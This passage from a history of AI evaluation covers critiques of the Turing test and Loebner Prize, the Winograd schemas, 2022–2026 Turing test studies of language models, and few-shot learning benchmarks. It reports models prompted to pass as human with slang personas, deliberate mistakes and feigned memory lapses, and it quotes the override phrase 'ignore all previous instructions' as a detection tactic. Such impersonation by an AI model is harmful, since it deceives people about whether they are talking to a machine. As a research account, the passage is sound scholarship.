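Shieber argued that restricting the topic destroyed the reason for using conversation, which Turing had chosen because it could cover almost anything. The restriction also failed to make the task well defined. If the topic was Washington, DC, for example, it was unclear whether a judge could ask if the city's zoo had many marmosets. One referee thought such questions strayed from the subject. A limited *task*, such as withdrawing money from a bank account by typing a request in English, would at least have had a clear measure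 of success.

Shieber also compared the contest to the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which was founded in 1959 and won in 1977. The necessary science existed by 1959, and the prize gave people a reason to apply it. Shieber imagined a similar prize in 1492, with a contest every year. The first winner uses springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so the next entrants build bigger springs, and after 25 years the committee announces that flight has made little progress. Epstein had concluded from the 1991 contest that there had been little progress since ELIZA.

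Shieber thought any behavioural test of the time was either far too hard or easy to beat with tricks. He saw the same problem in serious research. At the Message Understanding Conferences, where DARPA tested programs on extracting information from text, entrants were moving towards simpler methods such as spotting keywords. He proposed using Loebner's money to reward important discoveries instead, and only in years when there was one. The second contest, in 1992, had three programs, down from six, and Weintraub won again.

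Gonçalves recounts that in 1995 Minsky publicly urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and offered a reward to anyone who could stop the contest. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. The contest ran until 2019, when members of the public judged the chatbots knowing that none was human. Nobody won the $25,000 that Loebner offered for a program that judges could not tell from a person.

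### Hayes and Ford's case against the test

Shieber had accepted, for the sake of argument, that Turing's unrestricted test was sound. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that the test was a badly designed experiment and the wrong goal for AI. Some of their colleagues still took it as the goal. A textbook published two years earlier had defined AI as the effort to build a system that can reliably pass the Turing test.

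The Turing test succeeds by finding no difference, a design that psychology students learn early to avoid. When an interrogator cannot tell the machine from the person, the two may be alike, or the interrogator may have asked the wrong questions, and nobody can list the right questions in advance. Turing had hoped to avoid a dispute about what counts as intelligence, but the same dispute arises over what the interrogator should ask.

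Hayes and Ford added that the game rewards only complete success. A man who sounded unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would nearly always lose, so researchers could not use the game to measure partial progress. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* also objects that the test is all or nothing.

A careful experimenter could answer part of this. Drug regulators routinely judge whether two medicines are equivalent by deciding in advance how small a difference they will ignore. The share of games in which a machine fools the interrogator can also rise gradually, so it gives some measure of progress. But neither remedy settles what the interrogator should ask.

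The kind of ability the game rewards is harder to defend. In the three-party version, a machine wins by persuading the interrogator that its human opponent is the machine. It has to lie, hide any talent that people lack, and keep track of the impression it is making. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. Hayes and Ford thought researchers who pursued the test would end up making "an artificial con artist".

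The standard also shifts as people get used to machines. ELIZA's replies seemed quite human in the 1960s, but by 1991 judges could often identify a program by its resemblance to ELIZA. Clay lost votes for writing long, well-informed paragraphs. A pass may therefore mean different things in different decades, even under the same rules.

Their objection to the test as a goal would apply even if the experiment were perfect. The world has plenty of human intelligence, they wrote, and computers are useful largely because they are unlike people. A program would have to hide its best abilities to pass, and they compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They thought the goal also led researchers to disown their successes. Expert systems, which are programs for specialised jobs, worked well in their fields, but people called them failures because they worked nowhere else.

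This is a good argument about what engineers should build, but a weaker one about how to measure AGI, because people define AGI by comparison with human beings and must make that comparison somehow. Gonçalves objects that Hayes and Ford read Turing's thought experiment as the design for a practical one, but he finds their analysis compelling as a criticism of practical contests.

### Eugene Goostman

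Hayes and Ford misreported Turing's forecast as a demand that the machine succeed in 70% of games. A different misreading of the forecast led to the best-known claim that a machine had passed the test. On 7 June 2014, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, with 30 judges and five chatbots. Each judge held a typed conversation with each chatbot while also typing to a hidden person. The chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

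Three programmers had begun developing Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, in Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig. The boy's age excused gaps in his knowledge, and judges could forgive his grammar because English was not his first language. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it said it could not choose right now. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four, "maybe, three", and it gave much the same answer for an ant.

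Warwick took 30% as the pass mark, but Turing gave that figure as a forecast for about the year 2000, not as his criterion, and it is well below the 50% that guessing would give. Thirty judges are also too few to settle whether the program passed, since ten mistakes are compatible with a true error rate of about 17% to 53%.

A 30% pass mark would also mean that Goostman was not the first to pass. Weintraub's program had fooled half its judges in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59.3% of 1,334 votes at a festival in 2011. Scientific American wrote in 2017 that programs win mostly by not answering the questions. Goostman's result depended on a short test and lenient judges, and Aaronson showed how little the program could do by asking it a few questions.

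### The Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto had already proposed a replacement for the Turing test in 2011. He objected that the test forces a machine to invent a false identity, and that jokes and evasions can pass for conversation. Judges also make mistakes and disagree with one another. His Winograd schema challenge replaced judges and conversation with multiple-choice questions that each had one right answer.

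A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only one word or phrase. The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the original example in 1972. One sentence reads "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the other has "advocated" in place of "feared".

The machine has to say who "they" are. "They" are the councilmen if they feared violence and the demonstrators if they advocated it. Grammar allows either answer in both sentences, so readers have to rely on what they know about councils and protests.

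Levesque used pairs to block shortcuts. A program that always chose the first group mentioned, or the one nearest to the pronoun, would give the same answer to both sentences, because they have the same nouns in the same order. It would be right about only one of them and score 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, a program has to take account of the word that changes.

A program could still find a shortcut in the word that changes between the two versions of a Winograd schema. Levesque gave an example of a schema that was too easy, "The women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative. Only the women could be pregnant and only the pills could be carcinogenic, so a program could answer both versions just by knowing which adjectives go with which nouns. In a good schema, either candidate could sensibly go with either word. Such schemas were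 slow to write, and a collection by Ernest Davis of New York University, one of Levesque's collaborators, grew to somewhat over 140.

### How machines beat the schemas

The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for the best system to score above 90%, a little below the 92–96% that people achieve. Four contestants entered the first contest, in July 2016. The opening round used ambiguous pronouns from literary texts instead of matched pairs, and the best entry got 58% right. Nobody qualified for the second round, which would have used the schemas themselves. The organisers cancelled the next contest, planned for 2018.

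The scores on Levesque's kind of schema then rose within about two years.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Neural network trained on cause and effect, on 70 selected questions | 70% |
| 2018 | First system above chance on the full set | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Several language models combined | 63.7% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on similar questions | 90.1% |
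| 2020 | GPT-3, a larger language model without that extra training | 88.3% |

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives both the 57.1%, about 20 more correct answers than guessing would produce, and RoBERTa's 90.1%. RoBERTa's score on the original test rose after extra training on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar questions that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released in 2019. They had designed WinoGrande as a harder test and filtered out questions that a model could answer from statistical patterns in the wording.

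On WinoGrande itself, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, while people scored 94%, about the same as they had on the original schemas. A score that falls when only the questions change suggests that the system was using shortcuts. But some of this fall was deliberate, because the filter had removed questions that such models found easy. GPT-3's result shows that a model could do well without thousands of practice questions, although it may have seen some of the original schemas, which Davis had posted on the web. The scores alone cannot show how much either model relied on shortcuts.

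Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) reviewed the decade in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis and a co-author, Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the challenge. The paper accepted that machines had beaten the test but did not treat this as proof that they had common sense. It described the schemas only as sentences that "seem to require" commonsense knowledge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares the challenge to the Turing test, since systems could exploit weaknesses in either one without human-level intelligence. However, researchers had turned against the Turing test before machines could pass it, whereas they began to seriously doubt the schemas once machines scored about as well as people. Variants of the schemas survived in larger benchmarks, including GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

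### Leaving the Turing test behind

Hernández-Orallo wrote in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020) that the Turing test was no longer part of AI researchers' everyday vocabulary, even as a distant landmark. He considered the case against it already strong enough by the end of the 1990s. The test measures how human a machine seems, not how intelligent it is. Its results are also not comparable, because open-ended conversations differ too much. When a machine fools a judge, the result does not show whether the machine is good or the judge is bad. A machine that surpassed people could not score higher than one that matched them.

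Researchers found it easier to reject the Turing test than to agree on a replacement. Hernández-Orallo lists at least six papers titled "Beyond the Turing Test" or something similar. One of them, French's *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), called for computers that interact with people instead of imitating them. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a news item from a Cambridge research centre, the test was largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago but still influences discussions of AGI.

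Hernández-Orallo saw what came next as a cycle in which researchers set a challenge, machines reached the human score, and researchers set a harder one. He wanted testers to be able to choose each question based on the last answer, as they can in Turing's game but not with a fixed list of questions. A system with a mistaken picture of the world can still do well on typical questions, so a tester has to look for the unusual cases that expose the mistake. He proposed giving this job to a machine that learns which questions reveal most about the system it is testing. He and a colleague had outlined a test of this kind in 2010, but he acknowledged that such tests had made little progress since.

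## Language models pass the Turing test, 2022–2026

Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, began to pass the Turing test only after most AI researchers had given up on it. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months several groups were running the test again, with far more judges than the Loebner Prize had ever had.

### Tests with one hidden partner

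In the simplest version of the Turing test, a judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it was a person or a machine. Jannai and colleagues made this into an online game, described in *Human or Not?* (2023). In the first month, over 1.5 million people held more than 10 million two-minute conversations. Players recognised human partners 73% of the time and, according to Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), machines only 60% of the time. The machines used invented backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and some players pretended to be machines.

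In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, gave judges five minutes to decide whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They compared different prompts, the instructions that tell a language model how to behave. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games when it had the best prompt, and correctly identified real people in 66%. They took ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, for a person in 22% of games, and the language model GPT-3.5 in 20%.

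*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes a more controlled version with 500 participants, each of whom played once. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. If half their partners had been people and half GPT-4, they would have been right about 57% of the time. The 54% looks like a pass when compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The published version, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), adds a second experiment in which the gap between the model and real people disappeared. Students took the newer GPT-4o for a person 77% of the time and real people 71%.

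### Adding a third player

A third player makes the test harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person instead of with a general idea of how people write. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two is human, so can't call them both human. Language models did poorly at first. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes an experiment by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine of ten games, each about seven minutes long.

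Jones and Bergen reported the first pass of the test in March 2025, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026 and added a longer experiment.

For the original experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator exchanged messages with the human and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

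Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose these models and this persona because these had done best in a trial of seven models and five prompts. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA and the older GPT-4o, which had only the basic prompt.

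The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

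When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators judged it to be the human in almost three quarters of games. ELIZA served as a control, because interrogators who were guessing or not paying attention would have picked it half the time. They picked it in only 23% of games. Rahimov and colleagues think even 23% is too high for such a simple program and suspect a fault in the set-up. Some of these mistakes may have another explanation, since interrogators said they picked ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

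### What counts as a pass

Jones and Bergen counted a result as a pass if the machine's win rate was not significantly below 50%. Such a result is consistent with interrogators being unable to tell the machine from the person, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

With the persona, LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with the students, or 45%. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.08, but the test statistic beside it (*z* = −0.961) corresponds to about 0.17. A machine that interrogators could not tell from a person would do at least this badly about one time in six, so the result counts as a pass. But the result is also compatible with any true win rate from about 36% to 55%, and at a win rate of 40%, interrogators would be right 60% of the time.

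A small experiment makes this kind of pass easier. A machine that won only six of 20 games would still not be significantly below 50% at the usual 5% level. To show that a machine is nearly indistinguishable from a human, researchers would need an equivalence test like the one drug regulators use, with enough games to exclude any difference that matters. Ruling out a true win rate below 45%, for example, would take about 270 games if the machine won exactly half of them.

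Meeting the criterion can mean little. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games with the online participants, which was not significantly below 50% but also not significantly better than ELIZA's 20 of 73.

The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't have this problem, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. But a machine that wins 73% of the time is, strictly speaking, distinguishable from a person, because reversing the interrogators' verdicts would identify it correctly 73% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never outperform people in a Turing test, and that if it does, the experiment has gone wrong.

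Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, one might win most of the time because of their personality or writing style. A machine can therefore seem more human than most people, just as it might write better poetry. This reply is reasonable because interrogators compare each player with their own idea of a human, and a real person may fit that idea badly.

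### Longer conversations

Because five minutes leave little time to question two players, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which all interrogators had to talk for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. Conversations were nearly three times as long as before, with a median of 22 messages.

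This is good evidence that the earlier result did not depend on the five-minute limit, though all 205 participants came from Prolific. The students had been better interrogators in the short games, but nobody tested them in longer ones. LLaMa's win rate among online participants was also lower than the 65% it had achieved in five minutes, though the drop could be due to chance.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) removed the time limit and got the opposite result. To follow Turing's criterion more closely, they also ran 37 games between a man and a woman alongside 37 between a machine and a person. Interrogators at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97%), usually after about 12 minutes. They were right in only 16 of the 37 games between a man and a woman (43%), so GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed by Turing's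 standard.

It is less clear why GPT-4-Turbo failed. Game length had no significant effect on accuracy in this experiment, but there was only one mistake in the machine games, so an effect would have been hard to detect. The model and its prompt probably mattered a lot. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that had passed in San Diego, and its prompt told it to answer in formal language, almost the opposite of the slang-using persona. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may apply to other language models, but GPT-5's success in the 15-minute games counts against this.

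A Finnish experiment in May 2026 tested a newer model with no time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal written language. Their 36 participants each questioned the model and another person, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of the participants, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

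Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass, but it has the same statistical weakness as LLaMa's result. With undecided participants excluded, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. The prompt also helped the model by telling it to write about as much as the human had written. Even so, interrogators had plenty of time and still scored far below the 97% in New Zealand, so time alone is not enough to identify a language model.

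### Who deserves credit for the persona

The systems that passed in San Diego played a character that people had written for them. Critics had objected to the same tactic in PARRY and Eugene Goostman. Temtsin and colleagues point out that one prompt in the earlier two-party experiments told the model to be "young and kind of sassy", to know little and to be bad at maths. They think this persona may have won over judges, as Goostman's had.

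Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind. Without a prompt, a language model would fail for the trivial reason that it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could also train the persona into the model instead of using a prompt, which would hardly change what the experiment showed.

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either prompt, but the prompt describing a shy young person doubled its win rate from 36% to 73%. This makes it hard to treat the win rate as a measure of general intelligence. One possible explanation is that working out what seems human is part of intelligence, and that the basic prompt tested this ability while the persona prompt supplied the solution. Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure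 out what that takes.

The Finnish experiment suggests that newer models can invent a character that passes as human, though people still have to ask them to. Segersven and Henttonen told the model about the experiment and asked it to write the prompt, adding only the instruction about length. The model wrote that the aim was to be believable as an ordinary person, "not to appear intelligent or helpful". It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional memory lapses.

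### What the interrogators relied on

In the San Diego games, interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12% of conversations. They made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because models have learned from a great deal of writing about subjects such as love and the weather.

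Few interrogators used the most effective strategies, which were typing nonsense and trying a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Weintraub had suggested gibberish for exposing his own Loebner Prize program in 1991. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who tried these methods may have been better interrogators anyway.

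When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). A player's lack of knowledge was one of the more accurate reasons they gave. Interrogators can recognize a model that answers every question correctly, just as Turing expected them to recognize a machine that was too good at arithmetic.

Colloquial language often misled the Finnish interrogators. They cited it as a sign of a human in 23 judgements, of which two were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. They assumed that a machine would write formal Finnish, so the model did well by writing colloquially.

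More expert interrogators might make fewer of these mistakes. In San Diego, interrogators who said they knew a lot about language models or used chatbots often were not consistently more accurate. But they weren't necessarily experts, and none of these experiments used trained interrogators or specialists. Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines, so using lay judges follows his rules, but a machine that passes may still have faults that an expert would notice.

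In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked whether machine and human writing really are alike or people just miss the differences. They showed 3,824 people a short story about a social situation, with one human and one AI answer to a question about it. Some participants had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. The researchers used only correct answers, so nobody could identify the AI by its mistakes.

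They scored the judges on a scale called *d*′, where 0 means guessing and higher scores mean judges can tell the answers apart more easily.

| Judges and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| People looking for the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |

People could still beat chance against GPT-5, but only narrowly when they were looking for the human. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could separate GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored above 2 on both tasks. People were still paying attention to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. Frequent chatbot users were better at finding the AI answer.

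So judges can fail to tell a machine from a person even when the two differ in detectable ways. But this experiment had no live conversation, and nobody had asked the models to pass as human. A persona prompt that calls for slang and typing errors might remove some of the clues that the statistical model used.

Other AI judges have done much worse. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, where people were right 73% of the time and nine AI judges averaged 45%. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) compares AI judges of text, reusing 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego experiments. Judges who read a fixed transcript, whether people or AI models, can't ask follow-up questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), both kinds of judge only read other interrogators' conversations, and they judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did actual people.

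### From intelligence to humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen now interpret the test as a measure of how human a machine seems, not as a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, the most obvious difference between a machine and a person was the machine's lack of intelligence. Computers have since become very good at arithmetic, chess and recalling facts, so interrogators look for other differences, mostly social ones.

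In their view, the test measures how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human and differs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. Both ideas change as people get used to new machines. Segersven and Henttonen add that the result depends on which community the machine has to pass as a member of. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

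Jones and Bergen argue that the models did not win through superficial tricks alone, because a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than the real person about half the time, and avoiding suspicious grammar or vocabulary can't achieve that. But if interrogators decide largely on style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person without being better at anything else, as the judgements about colloquial Finnish suggest.

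Hayes and Ford, and also Hernández-Orallo, had raised this objection before any language model passed the test. The experiments support it by showing what interrogators ask and how a persona changes the score. By 2025, articles in Nature and Communications of the ACM discussed whether to retire the test.

### Stricter tests

Some researchers think the test should be harder. Rahimov and colleagues compared two versions, using a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the simple version, interrogators talked to one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, they took a quiz to check that they understood the task, then talked to a human player and the model at the same time for five minutes. The interrogator and the human player both earned a bonus if the interrogator chose correctly.

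When the model was prompted to act human, interrogators' accuracy rose from 44% (18 of 41) in the simple version to 71% (22 of 31) in the enhanced one. Without that prompt, it rose from 68% to 93%. The improvement is evidence that the set-up matters, but the experiment changed too many things at once to show which of them helped. The two versions also have different baselines. Every partner in the simple version was a machine, so someone who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%, whereas in the enhanced version that person would have had to choose between two players. Even in the enhanced version, a model far smaller than those in San Diego fooled 29% of interrogators when prompted to act human.

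Rahimov and colleagues propose a more demanding test, with experienced interrogators, expert human opponents, internet access, and tasks such as building a website or making a video. A machine that matched a skilled programmer at programming would show much more than an ability to make small talk. But the more the result depends on such tasks, the less necessary it is for the machine to pretend to be human.

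Jones and Bergen also suggest recruiting experts, paying for correct answers, letting interrogators practise with feedback, and extending conversations to an hour or more. A long-running bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor also requires much longer interviews. Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing at least 44 minutes per game, enough for about 97% of their games between a man and a woman to finish naturally. Di Maio and colleagues tried three-minute group chats in which people and language models all had to identify the humans. Their trial, with 17 people and 19 models, was too small to show much about how well models can pass.

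*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test without people, in which one AI model has to tell another copy of itself from a different model that is imitating it. The resulting ranking of nine language models broadly agreed with standard benchmarks. The judging model makes up its own questions and can adapt them to the answers, so no fixed list of questions can leak into training data.

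This version still tests imitation, however, and a capable model can fail it because it lacks a small piece of information. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a model that asks for a password that only its own copies have. Any other model would fail immediately. The researchers therefore define a variant in which, before the game begins, the imitator can question the model it has to imitate and find out the password.

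## Learning a new task from a few examples, 2011–2023

A Turing test measures what a machine can already do. In the 2010s, cognitive scientists and AI researchers developed tests of how quickly a machine could learn something new. Quick learning looked like better evidence of general intelligence because designers can prepare a system only for the tasks they foresee. A system that can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples should also handle many tasks that nobody thought to test.

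A deep neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simple units. The standard training sets were therefore large. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had about 6,000 training images of each digit, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs, had about 1,200 for each of 1,000 kinds of object. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his collaborators began publishing on how this differed from human learning. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum wrote in 2013 that a person can learn a new visual category from one example, while algorithms typically needed hundreds or thousands.

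### Omniglot

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared people and machines on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Twenty people drew each character, and the data include both their pen strokes and the finished images. According to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019), the alphabets have 14 to 55 characters each and range from Greek to Alienese, a script from the television series Futurama.

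In the main test, a participant saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 different ones from the same alphabet. A random guess would be wrong 95% of the time. The machines first trained on 30 other alphabets. Lake and colleagues also retrained some of the machines on only five, because most people know only one or a few alphabets.

| Participant | Errors | Errors after training on five alphabets |
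|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| People | 4.5% | – |
| Neural network designed for one-shot comparison | 8.0% | – |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) was the researchers' own system. It treats a character as a short program for drawing it, and assigns probabilities to programs, drawings and images together:

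$$P(\psi, \theta^{(1)}, \ldots, \theta^{(M)}, I^{(1)}, \ldots, I^{(M)}) = P(\psi) \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(I^{(m)} \mid \theta^{(m)})\, P(\theta^{(m)} \mid \psi)$$

Here $\psi$ is the character, defined by its strokes and how they join. Each $\theta^{(m)}$ is one person's attempt at drawing it, including any wobbles, and $I^{(m)}$ is the resulting image. From the training alphabets, BPL learns which pen movements are common and how much drawings of one character vary. Given a new character, it searches for the programs most likely to have produced the image. It then adjusts those programs to fit each of the 20 candidates and chooses the candidate they fit best. When the researchers removed its ability to build characters out of parts, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

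Lake and colleagues also ran what they called visual Turing tests. People and BPL each drew new examples of a character they had seen once, and judges tried to pick out the machine's drawings. The judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. When BPL and people invented new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, the judges were right 49% of the time. They were right 59% of the time when they could watch films of the strokes being made in order.

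BPL thus matched people at several kinds of learning from one example without being generally intelligent. It could learn only handwritten characters, and its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes. So learning quickly in a single domain, like winning at chess, was not enough to show general intelligence, which also required learning many different kinds of task quickly.

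### Frostbite and the argument from prior knowledge

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported that their Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned from the pixels on the screen and the score, had reached or passed human level on 29 of 49 Atari games. It failed on Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) calculated that the DQN had trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play. The professional gamer it was compared with had practised for about two hours. On Frostbite, the DQN still scored less than 10% as well as the professional.

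Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but one of them had reached only 19% after 116 hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes. This informal trial compared single games with an average, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

Lake and colleagues thought the difference lay in what people and networks learn. The DQN learned which action tends to raise the score for each pattern of pixels, while a person works out what the objects are, what they do and what the aim is. The person could then switch to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by only a few points, but the DQN would have to train again. They proposed that machines would need some of the abilities infants have, such as a basic grasp of physical objects and other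 people's goals. Machines would also need to build models of causes, assemble new ideas from old parts, and use earlier learning to speed up later learning.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people and the DQN were not really doing the same task. People come to a new game with years of experience of similar problems, while the DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people shouldn't either.

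Prior knowledge is a good explanation for quick learning, but it weakens few-shot learning as a proxy for intelligence. A machine may need only a few examples because it learns well or because it already knows most of what the task requires, and the number of examples can't distinguish the two. François Chollet later built a definition of intelligence around this problem.

### Meta-learning

Other researchers tried to make neural networks learn quickly by training them on thousands of small learning problems instead of one large one, an approach called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The usual format is N-way K-shot classification, in which the network receives K labelled examples of each of N new categories and must sort further examples into those categories. In a 5-way 1-shot problem, for instance, it receives one picture of each of five unfamiliar animals and then has to label new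 pictures of them. Random guessing would be right one time in five.

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, described one method:

1. The researchers pick a few categories at random from the training data, with a few labelled examples of each. These form the support set.
2. The network converts every image, including the one it has to label, into a list of numbers.
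3. It measures how similar the unlabelled image's numbers are to those of each image in the support set.
4. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and adds together the weights of examples that share a label. The label with the largest total is its answer.
5. The training process adjusts the network to make the right label more probable, then repeats the exercise with different categories.

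After training, the network gets categories it has never seen and goes through steps 2 to 4 without any further adjustment. For an unlabelled image $\hat{x}$ and a support set of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i, \qquad a(\hat{x}, x_i) = \frac{e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_i))}}{\sum_j e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_j))}}$$

where $f$ and $g$ convert images into numbers and $c$ measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose there are three categories with one example each, and the similarities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives the categories probabilities of about 51%, 26% and 23%, so the network chooses the first.

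Another well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), does change the network's weights for each new problem. It searches in advance for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training on the new examples will work well.

Matching networks got 93.8% of 20-way 1-shot problems right on Omniglot, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier network that Vinyals and colleagues tested. Photographs were much harder. The best result on 5-way 1-shot problems from miniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet made for this purpose, was 46.6%. A network trained on Omniglot got only 72% of MNIST digits right when given one example of each, although digits are handwritten characters too. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the method would stop working if new problems differed too much from the ones in training.

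The Omniglot scores were also less comparable with the 2015 results than they looked. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, pointed out that Vinyals and colleagues had mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and had enlarged the training set with rotated copies. Lake's group ran prototypical networks, a close relative of matching networks, on the original test. Their error rate rose from 4.0% on the easier version to 13.7%, about the same as the standard network's in 2015. With five training alphabets it was around 30%. Most researchers had also ignored the other tasks, such as drawing new examples, and nobody had built a new system that attempted all of them. Among systems that didn't artificially enlarge their training data, BPL kept the record on the original test until *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*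 (2021) reported a system that beat both BPL and people.

### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

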